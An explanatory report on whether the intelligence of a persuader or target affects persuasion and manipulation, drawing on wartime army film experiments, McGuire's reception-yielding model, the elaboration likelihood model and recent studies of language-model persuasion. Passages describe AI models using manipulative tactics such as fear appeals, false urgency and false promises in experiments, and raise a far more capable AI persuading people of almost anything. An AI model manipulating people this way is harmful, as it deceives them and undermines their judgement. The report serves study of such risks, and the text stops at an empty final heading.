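# Does greater intelligence in the persuader or the target change whether manipulation succeeds?

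## The question, its terms and how influence is measured

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether honestly or deceptively. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1940s, and one of their early questions was whether some people are easier to persuade than others. Intelligence is an obvious possible explanation for such a difference. Many people assume that intelligent people are hard to manipulate because they see through bad arguments, and that they also make good manipulators. These assumptions became more important in practice after late 2022, when companies began offering the public conversational language models, which are AI systems that learn to write and converse from large amounts of text. If ability makes a persuader effective, each more capable model should be more persuasive than the last, and if ability protects the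 target, the least able people should be the easiest to manipulate.

In this report, the persuader is the person or AI system that tries to change a belief, attitude or action, and the target is the one it tries to influence. The effects of the persuader's ability and the target's ability need separate evidence. Researchers can test whether the target's ability matters by keeping the persuader the same, for instance by sending one leaflet to people with high and low test scores. To test the persuader's ability, they can have a weak and a strong language model argue the same case to similar targets. A further question is whether the capability gap, the difference in ability between the two parties, matters in its own right.

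If success depended only on the gap in intelligence between persuader and target, a persuader with an IQ of 130 would do as well against a target with 115 as a persuader with 115 does against a target with 100. This would require extra ability to help persuaders as much as it protects targets. If it helps persuaders but doesn't protect targets, the persuader's ability alone explains the result. Testing for an effect of the gap therefore requires varying the ability of both persuader and target within one experiment. The boldest claim in this area, that a mind far more intelligent than ours could make us believe almost anything, is about the gap.

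### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving the target or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to talk Tonya out of a plan by giving her reasons. He might exaggerate the plan's drawbacks, make her feel guilty about it, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Some say that manipulation bypasses reason, others that it is a form of trickery, and others that it is a form of pressure. A minority doubt that any definition will fit.

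The disagreement affects how much a target's intelligence could matter. A target who is good at spotting falsehoods has some defence against trickery. Better reasoning may not help at all against an influence that bypasses conscious reasoning. Nagging and guilt trips work openly, and the target can understand exactly what is going on and still give in.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by AI systems. It defines rationally persuasive output as relying on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the target's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The paper also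 separates "process harm" from "outcome harm". Manipulation does process harm to a person's autonomy even if nothing bad comes of it. Outcome harm can follow even from honest persuasion, as when someone takes good advice about nutritious food and feeds a child a meal to which the child is allergic.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same conversation. They add that an argument in technical language the listener cannot follow does not count as rational persuasion and veers towards disguised manipulation. So whether the same words are an honest argument or something closer to manipulation can depend on what the listener is able to understand.

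Most experiments study persuasion, although the public worries mostly about manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out this mismatch in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, and their own study illustrates one ethical obstacle to removing it. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and researchers cannot defensibly inflict such harm on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues therefore worked with opinions on public policy and with fictitious investment funds and food supplements, and told participants the truth afterwards.

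The other obstacle is that a change of mind looks the same on a questionnaire whether a sound argument or a scare story produced it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore counted manipulative tactics separately, using a second language model to search the transcripts for eight of them, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They still call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", because participants may have responded to the honest parts of the conversation as well as the manipulative ones. Much of the evidence on intelligence and manipulation is strictly about intelligence and persuasion. Applying it to manipulation is an assumption, and probably a safer one for slanted political argument than for a confidence trick.

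### Four traits that are easy to confuse

"Smart" can mean several things. Intelligence is general mental ability as measured by tests. Psychologists commonly divide it into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on prior knowledge, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has accumulated. Education is the schooling a person has completed. It is a convenient stand-in for intelligence because it takes only one survey question to record, but it also reflects family income and opportunity. Issue knowledge is what the target already knows about the particular subject, such as a tax or a vaccine. Need for cognition is a "tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful cognitive activity". Researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", so this measures how much people want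 to think hard rather than how well they do it.

Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy hard thinking, is only weakly related to intelligence, and many people have one without the other. In *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025) pooled decades of studies and found that need for cognition had a correlation of 0.19 with fluid intelligence and 0.24 with crystallised intelligence. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At 0.19, someone in the top half for need for cognition has roughly a 56 percent chance of also being in the top half for fluid intelligence, compared with 50 percent if the traits were unrelated.

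Intelligence, subject knowledge and need for cognition may affect persuasion in different ways. High intelligence could help someone reading a one-sided leaflet for a new capital gains tax to follow the argument, and so be persuaded by it, but it could equally help them find its flaws. A tax accountant of average intelligence may know what the leaflet leaves out. A reader with a high need for cognition may study it to the end, while a cleverer but bored reader stops at the headline. The claim that smart people are harder to persuade could therefore be true of one trait and false of another, even for the same leaflet.

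Need for cognition and fluid intelligence also develop together. In *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart. Pupils with a higher need for cognition at the start gained more in fluid intelligence, and those with higher fluid intelligence gained more in need for cognition. A researcher who measures only one of these traits will therefore also capture part of the other's influence.

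None of these traits has an exact counterpart in AI persuaders. Researchers use benchmark scores (results on standard tests) or model scale (the computing power used to train the model) as stand-ins for general capability.

### How researchers measure influence

Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, describes the standard persuasion experiment as one in which individuals receive a detailed argument with very little social interaction. Most recent AI studies keep that design but replace the written argument with a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked British adults to rate their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The effect is the difference between their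 average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. If the controls average 46 and the others 55, the effect is 9 percentage points. Everyone could have moved 9 points, or one person in ten could have moved 90, so the effect is not the percentage of people who changed sides.

Identical scores from the following two studies would represent different amounts of influence, because their control groups did different things. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), controls chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, so the comparison excludes any effect of simply having a pleasant conversation. Controls in the study by Akbulut and colleagues read cards that argued for one side, so the comparison measures only what a conversation with the model adds beyond the effect of a slanted text.

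Some researchers count switches instead of averaging shifts. Akbulut and colleagues recorded a "flip" when a participant crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the model was arguing for, so a move from 45 to 55 counts but a longer one from 5 to 45 does not. They report the result as an odds ratio. If one person in five flips after reading the cards (odds of 1 to 4) and one in three after talking to the model (odds of 1 to 2), the odds ratio is 2. Where a question has a known right answer, researchers can count how many people abandon it for a wrong one, which comes closer to measuring deception. Wood describes experiments of this sort in which participants hear other people misjudge the length of a line and then give their own judgement. She also distinguishes public answers from private ones, since people may agree aloud only to be polite.

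Ratings cost participants nothing, so some studies put money at stake. Hackenburg and Wagner's team let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity and used the share donated as the outcome, so an increase of one percentage point is an extra penny per person on average. They measured attitudes and donations in separate experiments because a conversation that changes someone's opinion may not change their behaviour.

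Fraud is closest to what people usually fear from manipulation. Medical Xpress' *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults* (2023) describes a staged scam in which researchers posed as a government agency and contacted 644 older Americans by letter, email and telephone. They sorted the responses into no engagement, engagement with scepticism, and "conversion", meaning engagement without scepticism. Even conversion falls short of a real loss, because a real fraudster would still have had to get the money.

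### Moderators and random assignment

A moderator is a trait or condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. Asking whether intelligence protects people means asking whether it moderates persuasion, not whether intelligent people agree with the message. Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose half the participants score high on an intelligence test and half score low, and a coin toss decides who gets a persuasive conversation. Their average agreement afterwards is as follows.

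| | No persuasive conversation | Persuasive conversation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scorers | 40 | 52 | 12 points |
| Higher scorers | 55 | 61 | 6 points |

Among people who had the conversation, the higher scorers agree more, 61 against 52, because they started higher. The conversation moved them half as far as it moved the lower scorers. Someone who looked only at the column for people who had the conversation would find a positive correlation between intelligence and agreement and might wrongly conclude that clever people are easier to persuade.

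EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide for researchers who run experiments, puts this comparison into a formula. With the figures above it reads:

agreement = 40 + 12Z + 15X − 6ZX

Z is 1 for people who had the conversation and 0 for the rest, and X is 1 for higher scorers and 0 for lower scorers. The 15 is the difference between higher and lower scorers without the conversation. The −6 is the moderation, which statisticians call the interaction, and shows how much less the conversation moved higher scorers than lower scorers.

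Interactions are hard to detect. If the difference between two groups is half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes about sixteen times as many people as detecting the average effect. A small study that finds no moderation is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Finding a statistically significant effect among lower scorers but not among higher scorers does not establish moderation, because, as EGAP warns, the two effects may not differ reliably from each other. Testing many traits also raises the risk of false positives. With 14 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about one half. Hackenburg and Wagner's team tested 14 characteristics of their targets as moderators and corrected for this risk.

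A larger sample does not fix the remaining weakness, which is that researchers cannot randomly assign intelligence. They can randomly assign messages, which makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else, including age, politics, mood and trust in strangers. Any difference in outcome then comes from the message or from chance. But people with high IQ scores tend to differ from people with low ones in schooling, income, health and existing opinions. EGAP's guide therefore treats an interaction with a trait that researchers did not assign as a description of who moved more, not as proof that the trait was the cause. In the invented example, higher scorers could rise by at most 45 points and lower scorers by 60, which could account for part of the gap between 6 and 12.

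Researchers can adjust for differences like these only if they have measured them. They can also vary something close to ability, for example by distracting some readers or briefing some of them on the issue. Such experiments give good evidence about the effects of attention and knowledge at that moment, but they don't show the effects of higher ability over a lifetime.

AI persuaders are easier to study in this respect, because researchers can assign models to targets at random, as Hackenburg and Tappin's team did. Random assignment can show that one model persuades better than another, but not which of the model's features is responsible. Commercial models differ both in scale and in post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text, and developers keep the details private. The team therefore gave the same post-training to openly available models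 of different sizes, so that differences in post-training could not be mistaken for effects of scale. Researchers cannot do the equivalent with people. They can assign debaters to targets at random, but each debater's intelligence comes with their confidence, practice and charm.

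## Army films shown to soldiers: does the target's intelligence matter?

In 1942 General George Marshall, the US Army's Chief of Staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make documentaries explaining to new soldiers why their country was at war. Capra made seven, each about 50 minutes long, and the army made the series, *Why We Fight*, part of its training. A research unit in the War Department then ran experiments to test how the films affected the soldiers who watched them. Three of its psychologists, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949).

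Their experiments are suited to testing whether a target's intelligence matters, because the message was the same for everyone and the draft had brought together men of very different abilities, from farm hands who had left school early to college graduates. Some companies saw a film and others did not, and the researchers compared their answers to questionnaires given about a week later. An intelligence test would have broken the promise that answers were anonymous, so the researchers relied mostly on how far each man had gone in school. Lowery and De Fleur explain in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that schooling was closely related both to IQ and to scores on the army's own classification test.

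Schooling is still a rough measure of intelligence, because many able boys in the 1920s and 1930s left school when their families needed the wages.

### What the films taught and what they changed

Men with more schooling learned far more. On a 29-item test of facts from the films, men who had only finished grade school learned 16.3 percent of the items on average, high school men 36.6 percent and college men 54.2 percent. The differences were wider on the hardest items. Part of the advantage probably came from prior knowledge, since new facts are easier to learn when they relate to facts a person already knows. On a test about map-reading, the subject of another army film, college men already knew 37.1 percent of the answers before they saw the film, compared with 26.1 percent for grade school men.

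The films had much less effect on opinions, and almost none on willingness to fight, which the army most wanted to raise. After *The Battle of Britain*, 41 percent of the men who had seen it preferred to join the fighting overseas, against 38 percent of those who had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The men had understood the film and mostly believed it, so disbelief does not explain the failure. About 65 percent of viewers thought it gave a true picture of events, and another 33 percent thought it essentially true if one-sided at times.

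When the films did change opinions, ability did not always have the same effect. A 1949 summary by the Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book, reports that ability was the only background trait consistently and closely related to the films' effects. Abler men learned more, but only some opinions changed more among them. Hovland and his colleagues found that these were usually opinions abler men had already been more inclined to hold. Other opinions tended to change more among the less able.

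The authors' explanation was that persuasion depends on both learning and what they called acceptance. A soldier has to take in the film's facts and then accept that they support its conclusion. Abler men took in more facts, but they were also more critical of the conclusions the film's makers drew from them. When a conclusion depended on many facts or difficult ones, the men who changed their minds were mostly the abler ones. Less able men often changed their minds because of a few easy facts, including some that abler men did not consider good evidence. Lowery and De Fleur describe these two results as "informed" and "uninformed" opinion.

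One point in this explanation's favour is that film moved abler men more towards opinions already common among them, even though fewer of them were left to convert. But the popularity of an opinion among educated men is a poor measure of how sound it is. They may have shared a view because they read the same newspapers, and then accepted the film's version because it was familiar.

Lowery and De Fleur conclude that less educated people are easier to sway with propaganda. The army's results support this for opinions that rest on thin or simple evidence. For more demanding arguments, the results suggest that more educated people were easier to sway. Those arguments were also propaganda, in the sense that the army had commissioned them to produce a particular belief.

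### A radio talk with and without the other side

The films had not been made as experiments, so nobody could say which of their features had influenced which soldiers. In 1945 the same team wrote its own message, a radio talk arguing that the Pacific war would last at least two years after victory in Europe, and prepared two versions that differed in one feature. Germany was close to defeat, and the army worried that soldiers expected Japan to collapse soon afterwards. Schramm (1960) reprints the team's report in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

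The one-sided version ran for about fifteen minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the size of the army it still had at home and the determination of its people. The two-sided version kept all of this and added about four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. It reached the same conclusion and did not give the two sides equal time.

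Eight platoons heard one version during their weekly orientation hour, eight heard the other, and eight heard neither. The men had all answered a general survey the week before, and they answered a second questionnaire straight after the talk. The researchers disguised the purpose of both so that the men would not realise they were in an experiment. Of the 625 men who completed both, 214 had heard the first version, 214 the second, and 197 neither.

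The researchers measured the "net change" in the men's estimates of how long the war would last. They took the percentage of men who lengthened their estimate by at least half a year, subtracted the percentage who shortened it by at least half a year, and then subtracted the same difference for the men who had heard no talk. The two versions did equally well over the whole sample, but their effects differed when the researchers separated the men by schooling, and then by what they had expected before the talk.

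| Net percentage who moved to a longer estimate | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not finish high school** | 46 | 31 |
| expected a short war at first | 44 | 51 |
| expected a long war at first | 64 | −3 |
| **Finished high school** | 35 | 49 |
| expected a short war at first | 30 | 44 |
| expected a long war at first | 39 | 54 |

The one-sided talk moved more of the non-graduates than of the graduates, by 11 percentage points, and the two-sided talk moved more of the graduates, by 18 points. Schooling was therefore related to which version persuaded these men, but it made little overall difference to how easily they were persuaded. Averaged over the two versions, the talk moved 38.5 percent of non-graduates and 42 percent of graduates.

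The two-sided talk did poorly among non-graduates because of one small group, those who already expected a long war. In this group, the one-sided talk had a net effect of 64 percent and the two-sided talk had none. Only about one man in four had expected a long war, so the group probably contained about 25 or 30 men for each version. Non-graduates who had expected a short war responded slightly better to the two-sided version, as did every group of graduates.

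Hovland and his colleagues calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. That calculation overstates the strength of the evidence for two reasons. They made four such comparisons, which raised the odds that at least one would show a large gap by chance. They also assigned whole platoons to the talks, and men who live and train together tend to think alike, so 214 men from eight platoons provide less evidence than 214 men assigned individually would. The team chose not to repeat the experiment at another camp because the news from the Pacific was changing too quickly.

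The authors suggest that hearing both sides may have failed with men who had little schooling and already agreed because they understood the talk and learned of American advantages they had never considered, which gave them new reasons to doubt it. Lowery and De Fleur think that the men were confused by the talk and did not follow it. A few questions about its content could have shown which explanation was right.

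Knowledge mattered too. Both versions left out the possibility that Russia would join the war against Japan, because the army could take no position on it. The omission stood out more in the two-sided version, which seemed to cover everything. Of the men who heard it, 23 percent wrote on the questionnaire that it had not mentioned Russia, against 13 percent for the one-sided version, and the difference was larger among the better educated. Among men who had expected a short war and counted on a great deal of Russian help, the two-sided talk was more effective than the one-sided talk by only 7 percentage points, compared with 16 among those who had not counted on Russia. Those groups had between 66 and 86 men each, so the difference between 7 and 16 could easily be chance, but the written comments show that many listeners noticed the omission.

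The talk's forecast was wrong, though most military experts had thought its case was correct. Japan surrendered about three months after victory in Europe, following the use of atomic bombs that hardly anyone in the War Department had known about. The men who changed their minds after hearing the talk had therefore moved further from the truth.

### McGuire's model of reception and yielding

In 1968 the American psychologist William McGuire proposed a model that could account for results running in both directions. Reception means attending to a message and understanding it, and yielding means accepting it once it has been understood. A message that nobody takes in persuades nobody, and neither does one that everybody understands and rejects. McGuire therefore multiplied the two:

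probability of influence = probability of reception × probability of yielding

The second probability applies only to people who have received the message. If 60 percent of an audience understand an advertisement and half of them accept it, the advertisement influences 30 percent of the audience.

McGuire's main idea was that a trait can raise one of the two probabilities while lowering the other. Intelligence helps people follow an argument, which raises reception. It also helps them find the argument's flaws and defend what they already think, which lowers yielding. Whether intelligence makes people easier or harder to influence depends on which effect is larger, and that depends on the message. The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

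| Message | | Low ability | Middle ability | High ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately difficult | Reception | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| | Yielding | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| | **Influence** | **0.24** | **0.30** | **0.18** |
| Easy | Reception | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| | Yielding | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| | **Influence** | **0.72** | **0.475** | **0.20** |
| Hard but sound | Reception | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| | Yielding | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
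| | **Influence** | **0.08** | **0.28** | **0.48** |

With the moderately difficult message, people of middle ability are the easiest to influence. Going from low to middle ability doubles reception, from 0.3 to 0.6, and cuts yielding to five eighths of its previous level, so influence rises by a quarter (2 × 5/8 = 1.25). Going from middle to high ability multiplies reception by only 1.5 and cuts yielding to two fifths of its previous level, so influence falls by 40 percent. In general, extra ability makes a person easier to influence when it raises reception by a larger factor than it lowers yielding.

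Almost everyone understands the easy message, so ability changes the result mainly through its effect on yielding, and influence drops steeply as ability rises. The hard message is sound, so people who understand it have less reason to reject it, and yielding falls only from 0.8 to 0.6 as ability rises. Few people of low ability can follow the hard message, so the ablest people are six times as likely to be influenced by it as the least able (0.48 against 0.08).

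The hard message also shows that failing to understand an argument can protect a person from it. Someone who cannot follow a complicated case for a bad investment will not invest because of it. Similarly, a language model judging an argument has to be able to follow it before it can be persuaded.

Persuaders can weaken this protection by making themselves easier to understand. Another army experiment had viewers actively practice a film's content instead of only watching it. The Social Science Research Council's summary reports that this made practically no difference to able, motivated men learning easy material, and helped most with less able, unmotivated men learning difficult material. In the model's terms, the technique raised reception most where it had been lowest. If the message were misleading, it would expose the least able people to it.

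### Can the model be wrong?

McGuire's model fits the army film results well. Opinions that depended on difficult facts changed more among the more able men, while opinions that needed only a few simple facts often changed more among the less able. But McGuire published the model nineteen years after Hovland and his colleagues reported those results, so it did not predict them.

A serious objection is that the model could have fitted almost any result. In the model, reception rises with ability and yielding falls, but how fast each changes is not fixed in advance, so someone who already knows the result can choose curves to match it. The worked figures already produce a rise, a fall and a hump. The model can also make people of middle ability the hardest to influence. If reception is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three levels of ability, and yielding is 0.8, 0.3 and 0.25, then influence is 0.20,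 0.15 and 0.20.

The two-sided radio talk shows how the model can be made to fit either result. Supporters can say that the talk did worse with non-graduates because the extra arguments lowered reception by complicating it, or lowered yielding by planting doubts. If it had done better with them, supporters could have said that answering the men's objections raised yielding.

McGuire replied that the type of message determines the prediction. He argued that reception matters more in some situations and yielding in others, and that a researcher can tell beforehand which it will be. When a message is so simple that everybody understands it, differences in reception cannot matter, and the model predicts that more intelligent people will be harder to influence. When a message is complex and well supported, the model predicts that this relation will weaken or reverse. If an experimenter wrote an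 easy and a hard version of the same sound argument, and more intelligent people resisted the hard version more strongly than the easy one, that would be evidence against the model.

This reply works only if researchers judge a message's difficulty separately from whether it persuades. They can do that by giving one group a comprehension quiz before testing the message on another. If they call a message hard because the people it persuaded were the able ones, the argument is circular. Even with a quiz, the model predicts the direction of a change better than its size, because a quiz measures reception and nothing equally direct measures yielding.

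Some evidence suggests that comprehension affects persuasion, but the findings are mixed. According to Chaiken (1980), much of the persuasion research of the time assumed that any audience trait must work through either reception or yielding. Chaiken also cites several studies, including one by Eagly and Warren (1976), in which better comprehension went with more opinion change. By contrast, *Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) argues that competence is unlikely to affect attitudes through reception. It reports two studies testing whether competent people instead change their minds less or more because of the counterarguments they produce while listening. If that argument is correct, ability affects persuasion mostly through yielding, and the model's hump should be rare.

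From the late 1960s, many psychologists became less interested in how much of a message people learned and more interested in what they thought in reply. Their work also exposed a gap in McGuire's formula, which assumes that people cannot be influenced by a message they don't understand. People who cannot follow an argument often go along with it because the speaker seems to be an expert. Briñol and Petty, in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, list such shortcuts among several ways a trait can affect persuasion. They note that people who want an accurate answer but cannot process the information are likely to look for simple signs of accuracy, such as a credible source. Their chapter also covers need for cognition, which affects how closely people examine an argument, whatever their ability.

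Allowing for these shortcuts can change the model's prediction a great deal. Suppose that anyone who fails to understand the hard message still has a 50 percent chance of accepting it because an impressive expert delivers it. The chance of influence becomes:

reception × yielding + (1 − reception) × 0.5

With the same illustrative figures, the chance of being influenced is now 0.53 for people of low ability, 0.58 for middle ability and 0.58 for high ability. The most able people were six times as likely to be influenced as the least able before, and are now only about a tenth more likely. Being unable to follow a difficult message no longer protects people from its influence. El-Sayed and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they classed incomprehensible technical argument as close to disguised manipulation.

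### What the pooled experiments found

In the meta-analysis *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, Rhodes and Wood (1992) statistically combined the results of experiments that had measured either trait in the target. They used recall of the message as an indicator of reception, and found that less intelligent people were, on average, more easily influenced than more intelligent people. This is the best evidence from the period for the common belief that intelligence protects people against influence.

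Rhodes and Wood also looked for McGuire's hump and found one for self-esteem, where people in the middle of the range were easier to influence than people at either end. They could not test for the same pattern in intelligence with the available data.

Researchers can detect a curve only if they compare at least three levels of ability, and many experiments split their participants into just a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half. If a third of the participants belong to each level of ability in the table, the lower half contains all the low-ability people and half of the middle group. For the moderately difficult message, the average influence is 0.26 in the lower half and 0.22 in the upper half. The experimenter would report that intelligence makes people slightly harder to influence, and would miss that the middle group was the easiest to influence.

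Recruiting only university students produces a similar error. If students come mainly from the middle and upper parts of the ability range, an experiment on them would compare 0.30 with 0.18 and show a clear protective effect. It would miss people of low ability, for whom the model predicts the opposite trend. The army's samples did not have this problem, and they gave mixed results.

The average also depends on what the participants read or heard. Experimenters usually write messages that their participants can understand. McGuire's model predicts that more intelligent people will resist easy messages more, so an average taken mostly over easy messages should match Rhodes and Wood's result. But it would also match if intelligence protected people from every kind of message. The pooled result cannot show which explanation is right, and the two make different predictions about long, intricate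 and well-supported arguments for something false, the case that matters most for very capable persuaders.

Recall is also an imperfect measure of reception, because people can forget a message they understood. Hovland's team tested some soldiers one week after they saw *The Battle of Britain* and others nine weeks after. The nine-week group remembered only about half as many facts, but the film had a larger effect on their answers to more than half of 15 opinion questions. People can evidently keep an opinion after forgetting the facts that led to it. The delay between message and test can therefore change how strongly recall and persuasion appear to be connected.

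### Corrections to false information

More recent experiments have tested how people respond when they learn that something they were told was false. Dolan (2017), in *‘Fake news’ study finds incorrect information can’t be corrected simply by pointing*, reports on research in the journal *Intelligence* which found that people of higher ability were better at revising an attitude after such a correction. PsyPost's *High fluid intelligence boosts ability to accept corrected misinformation* describes a later experiment with a similar finding for fluid intelligence. Participants in that experiment received misinformation about trust-based working time, where employers do not record their employees' hours.

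A correction is itself an attempt to change someone's mind, and it changed the abler participants' minds more. This left them less affected by the falsehood, which is why the results look like protection. In McGuire's terms, the correction resembles the hard but sound message. The reader has to work out which impressions depended on the false claim and undo only those, and then has little reason to resist.

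The same person can therefore count as harder or easier to influence, depending on whether one measures the effect of the original falsehood or of the correction. A manipulator could also exploit the skill by issuing a false correction of something true, though neither experiment tested that. The later experiment used a subject that few people feel strongly about. Hutmacher, one of the researchers, wants it repeated on politicised subjects such as climate change, where people may not want to accept the correction.

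## Exam proposals and a chatbot that was always wrong: knowledge and willingness to think

In McGuire's model, persuasion depends on whether people understand a message and then accept it. But people can understand a message and hardly think about it. In the late 1970s, the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo began to develop the elaboration likelihood model, a theory based on how much people think about a message. They use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about the message's arguments.

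Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, give the example of a Treasury Secretary who proposes a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new rules. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route, where the merits of the arguments decide the outcome. Another citizen backs the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or rejects it because he finds any tax increase unacceptable. This is the peripheral route, where people rely on a cue, which is a simple sign such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

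How much a person thinks about a message depends on motivation and ability. Petty and Cacioppo count need for cognition and the issue's relevance to the person's life as motivation. They count prior knowledge, freedom from distraction and the clarity of the message as ability. General intelligence presumably belongs under ability too.

According to the model, attitudes that come from careful thought also last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to later counterarguments. This complicates the idea that thinking protects people, because a careful thinker won over by a clever but false argument should be harder to win back than someone who just liked the speaker.

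### An unwelcome exam

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the theory on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students listened to a recorded proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Some were told that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and others that it would come in ten years. Some were told that the proposal was based on a report by a commission under a Princeton professor, and others that the report was by a class at a local high school. Some heard strong arguments that cited data, for example that such exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. Others heard weak arguments that relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who had taken one of these exams and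 now had a prestigious academic job.

When the exam could affect the students personally, the quality of the arguments influenced their attitudes more than the source did. When it was ten years away, the source mattered more, and the professor's commission won reliably more agreement than the high school class only in this case. The effect of relevance on the source's influence only just reached statistical significance, so the evidence for it was weak. But students were randomly assigned to the versions, so the groups were about equally intelligent on average. Similar students could therefore respond to evidence or to credentials, depending on whether they had a reason to think.

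Petty and colleagues chose as "strong" the arguments that had mostly drawn favourable thoughts from an earlier group, and as "weak" those that had drawn objections. A strong argument in this sense does not have to be true, so a skilled liar could write one.

Some psychologists doubt that there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit two-route theories with explaining why a source's expertise has different effects in different circumstances, but they argue for a single process in which a speaker's credentials and arguments are both evidence, and whichever is longer or more complicated takes more effort to process. In the exam experiment, students learned about the source in a sentence or so but heard eight arguments. The dispute makes little difference here, because on either account people who are willing and able to make an effort will respond more to complicated arguments.

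### Selective persuasion

In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested whether a lasting trait, need for cognition, would have the same effect as relevance, which depends on the situation. They gave students high or low in the trait strong or weak arguments for university policies that students disliked. According to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook summary, students high in need for cognition viewed the exam proposal more favourably after strong arguments than after weak ones, while students low in it were less sensitive to the difference. This fits a later experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues (1986), *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion*, which found that people high in need for cognition were more likely to think about a message and elaborate on it.

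Some invented figures show why this isn't general resistance. They give the average shift in agreement, in points, after reading a message.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | +8 | +4 | +6 |
| High need for cognition | +16 | −4 | +6 |

A researcher who tested only the strong message would conclude that people who enjoy thinking are twice as easy to persuade, while testing only the weak message would suggest that it backfires on them. Averaged over both messages, the two groups moved equally far. If real people behave like this, a high need for cognition should help them resist crude manipulation but could make them more vulnerable to a well-constructed false case.

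The difference between the groups should also depend on the stakes. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Need for Cognition* notes that people low in the trait can think as much and as well as other people when a situation strongly calls for it. Someone who doesn't enjoy puzzles may still read a mortgage contract closely.

### Does the 1983 result replicate?

In *Many Labs 3* (2016), Ebersole and colleagues repeated ten well-known psychology experiments, including Cacioppo, Petty and Morris's, with students at 20 universities and an online sample. Their main aim was to see whether results varied over the academic term. They did not replicate the finding that argument quality mattered more to people high in need for cognition.

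Luttrell, Petty and Xu responded in *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications* (2017). They argued that the Many Labs team had departed from the best methods for producing the effect, for instance in the length of the message, since a very short text gives a keen thinker little to work on. They tested this by randomly assigning participants to either the Many Labs procedure or one they considered better. The effect appeared only with their own procedure.

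In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017), Ebersole and colleagues then repeated this comparison with about 1,200 people at nine sites. They too found the effect with the improved procedure, but it was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu's. They did not find reliable evidence that the improved procedure worked better than the original Many Labs one.

Strong doubt about the effect no longer seems warranted, because the researchers who had failed to find it later did, in a larger sample than its defenders had used. But the effect is probably small. An experiment with about a hundred participants would usually miss it, and it helps little in predicting how any one person will respond to a message.

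### What people can call to mind

Knowledge is the other half of the model, since a keen reader who knows nothing about a subject has little to test an argument against. In *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) studied working knowledge, the relevant facts and experiences a person can bring to mind. They measured it by having people write down what they knew about an issue, then gave them a message that opposed their view.

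People who could recall a lot judged the message by its arguments, and weak arguments did poorly with them. People who could recall little were more persuaded by a long message than by a short one. Wood and colleagues suggest that people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength because, in most people's experience, compelling cases tend to be longer and more detailed.

Working knowledge, like an accountant's knowledge of bookkeeping, is specific to a subject, so a brilliant person can lack it. People who know a subject also tend to care about it, so they may resist persuasion because the issue matters to them rather than because of what they know. An experimenter can separate the effects of knowing and caring only by teaching some people the facts.

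### Five conversations with a chatbot

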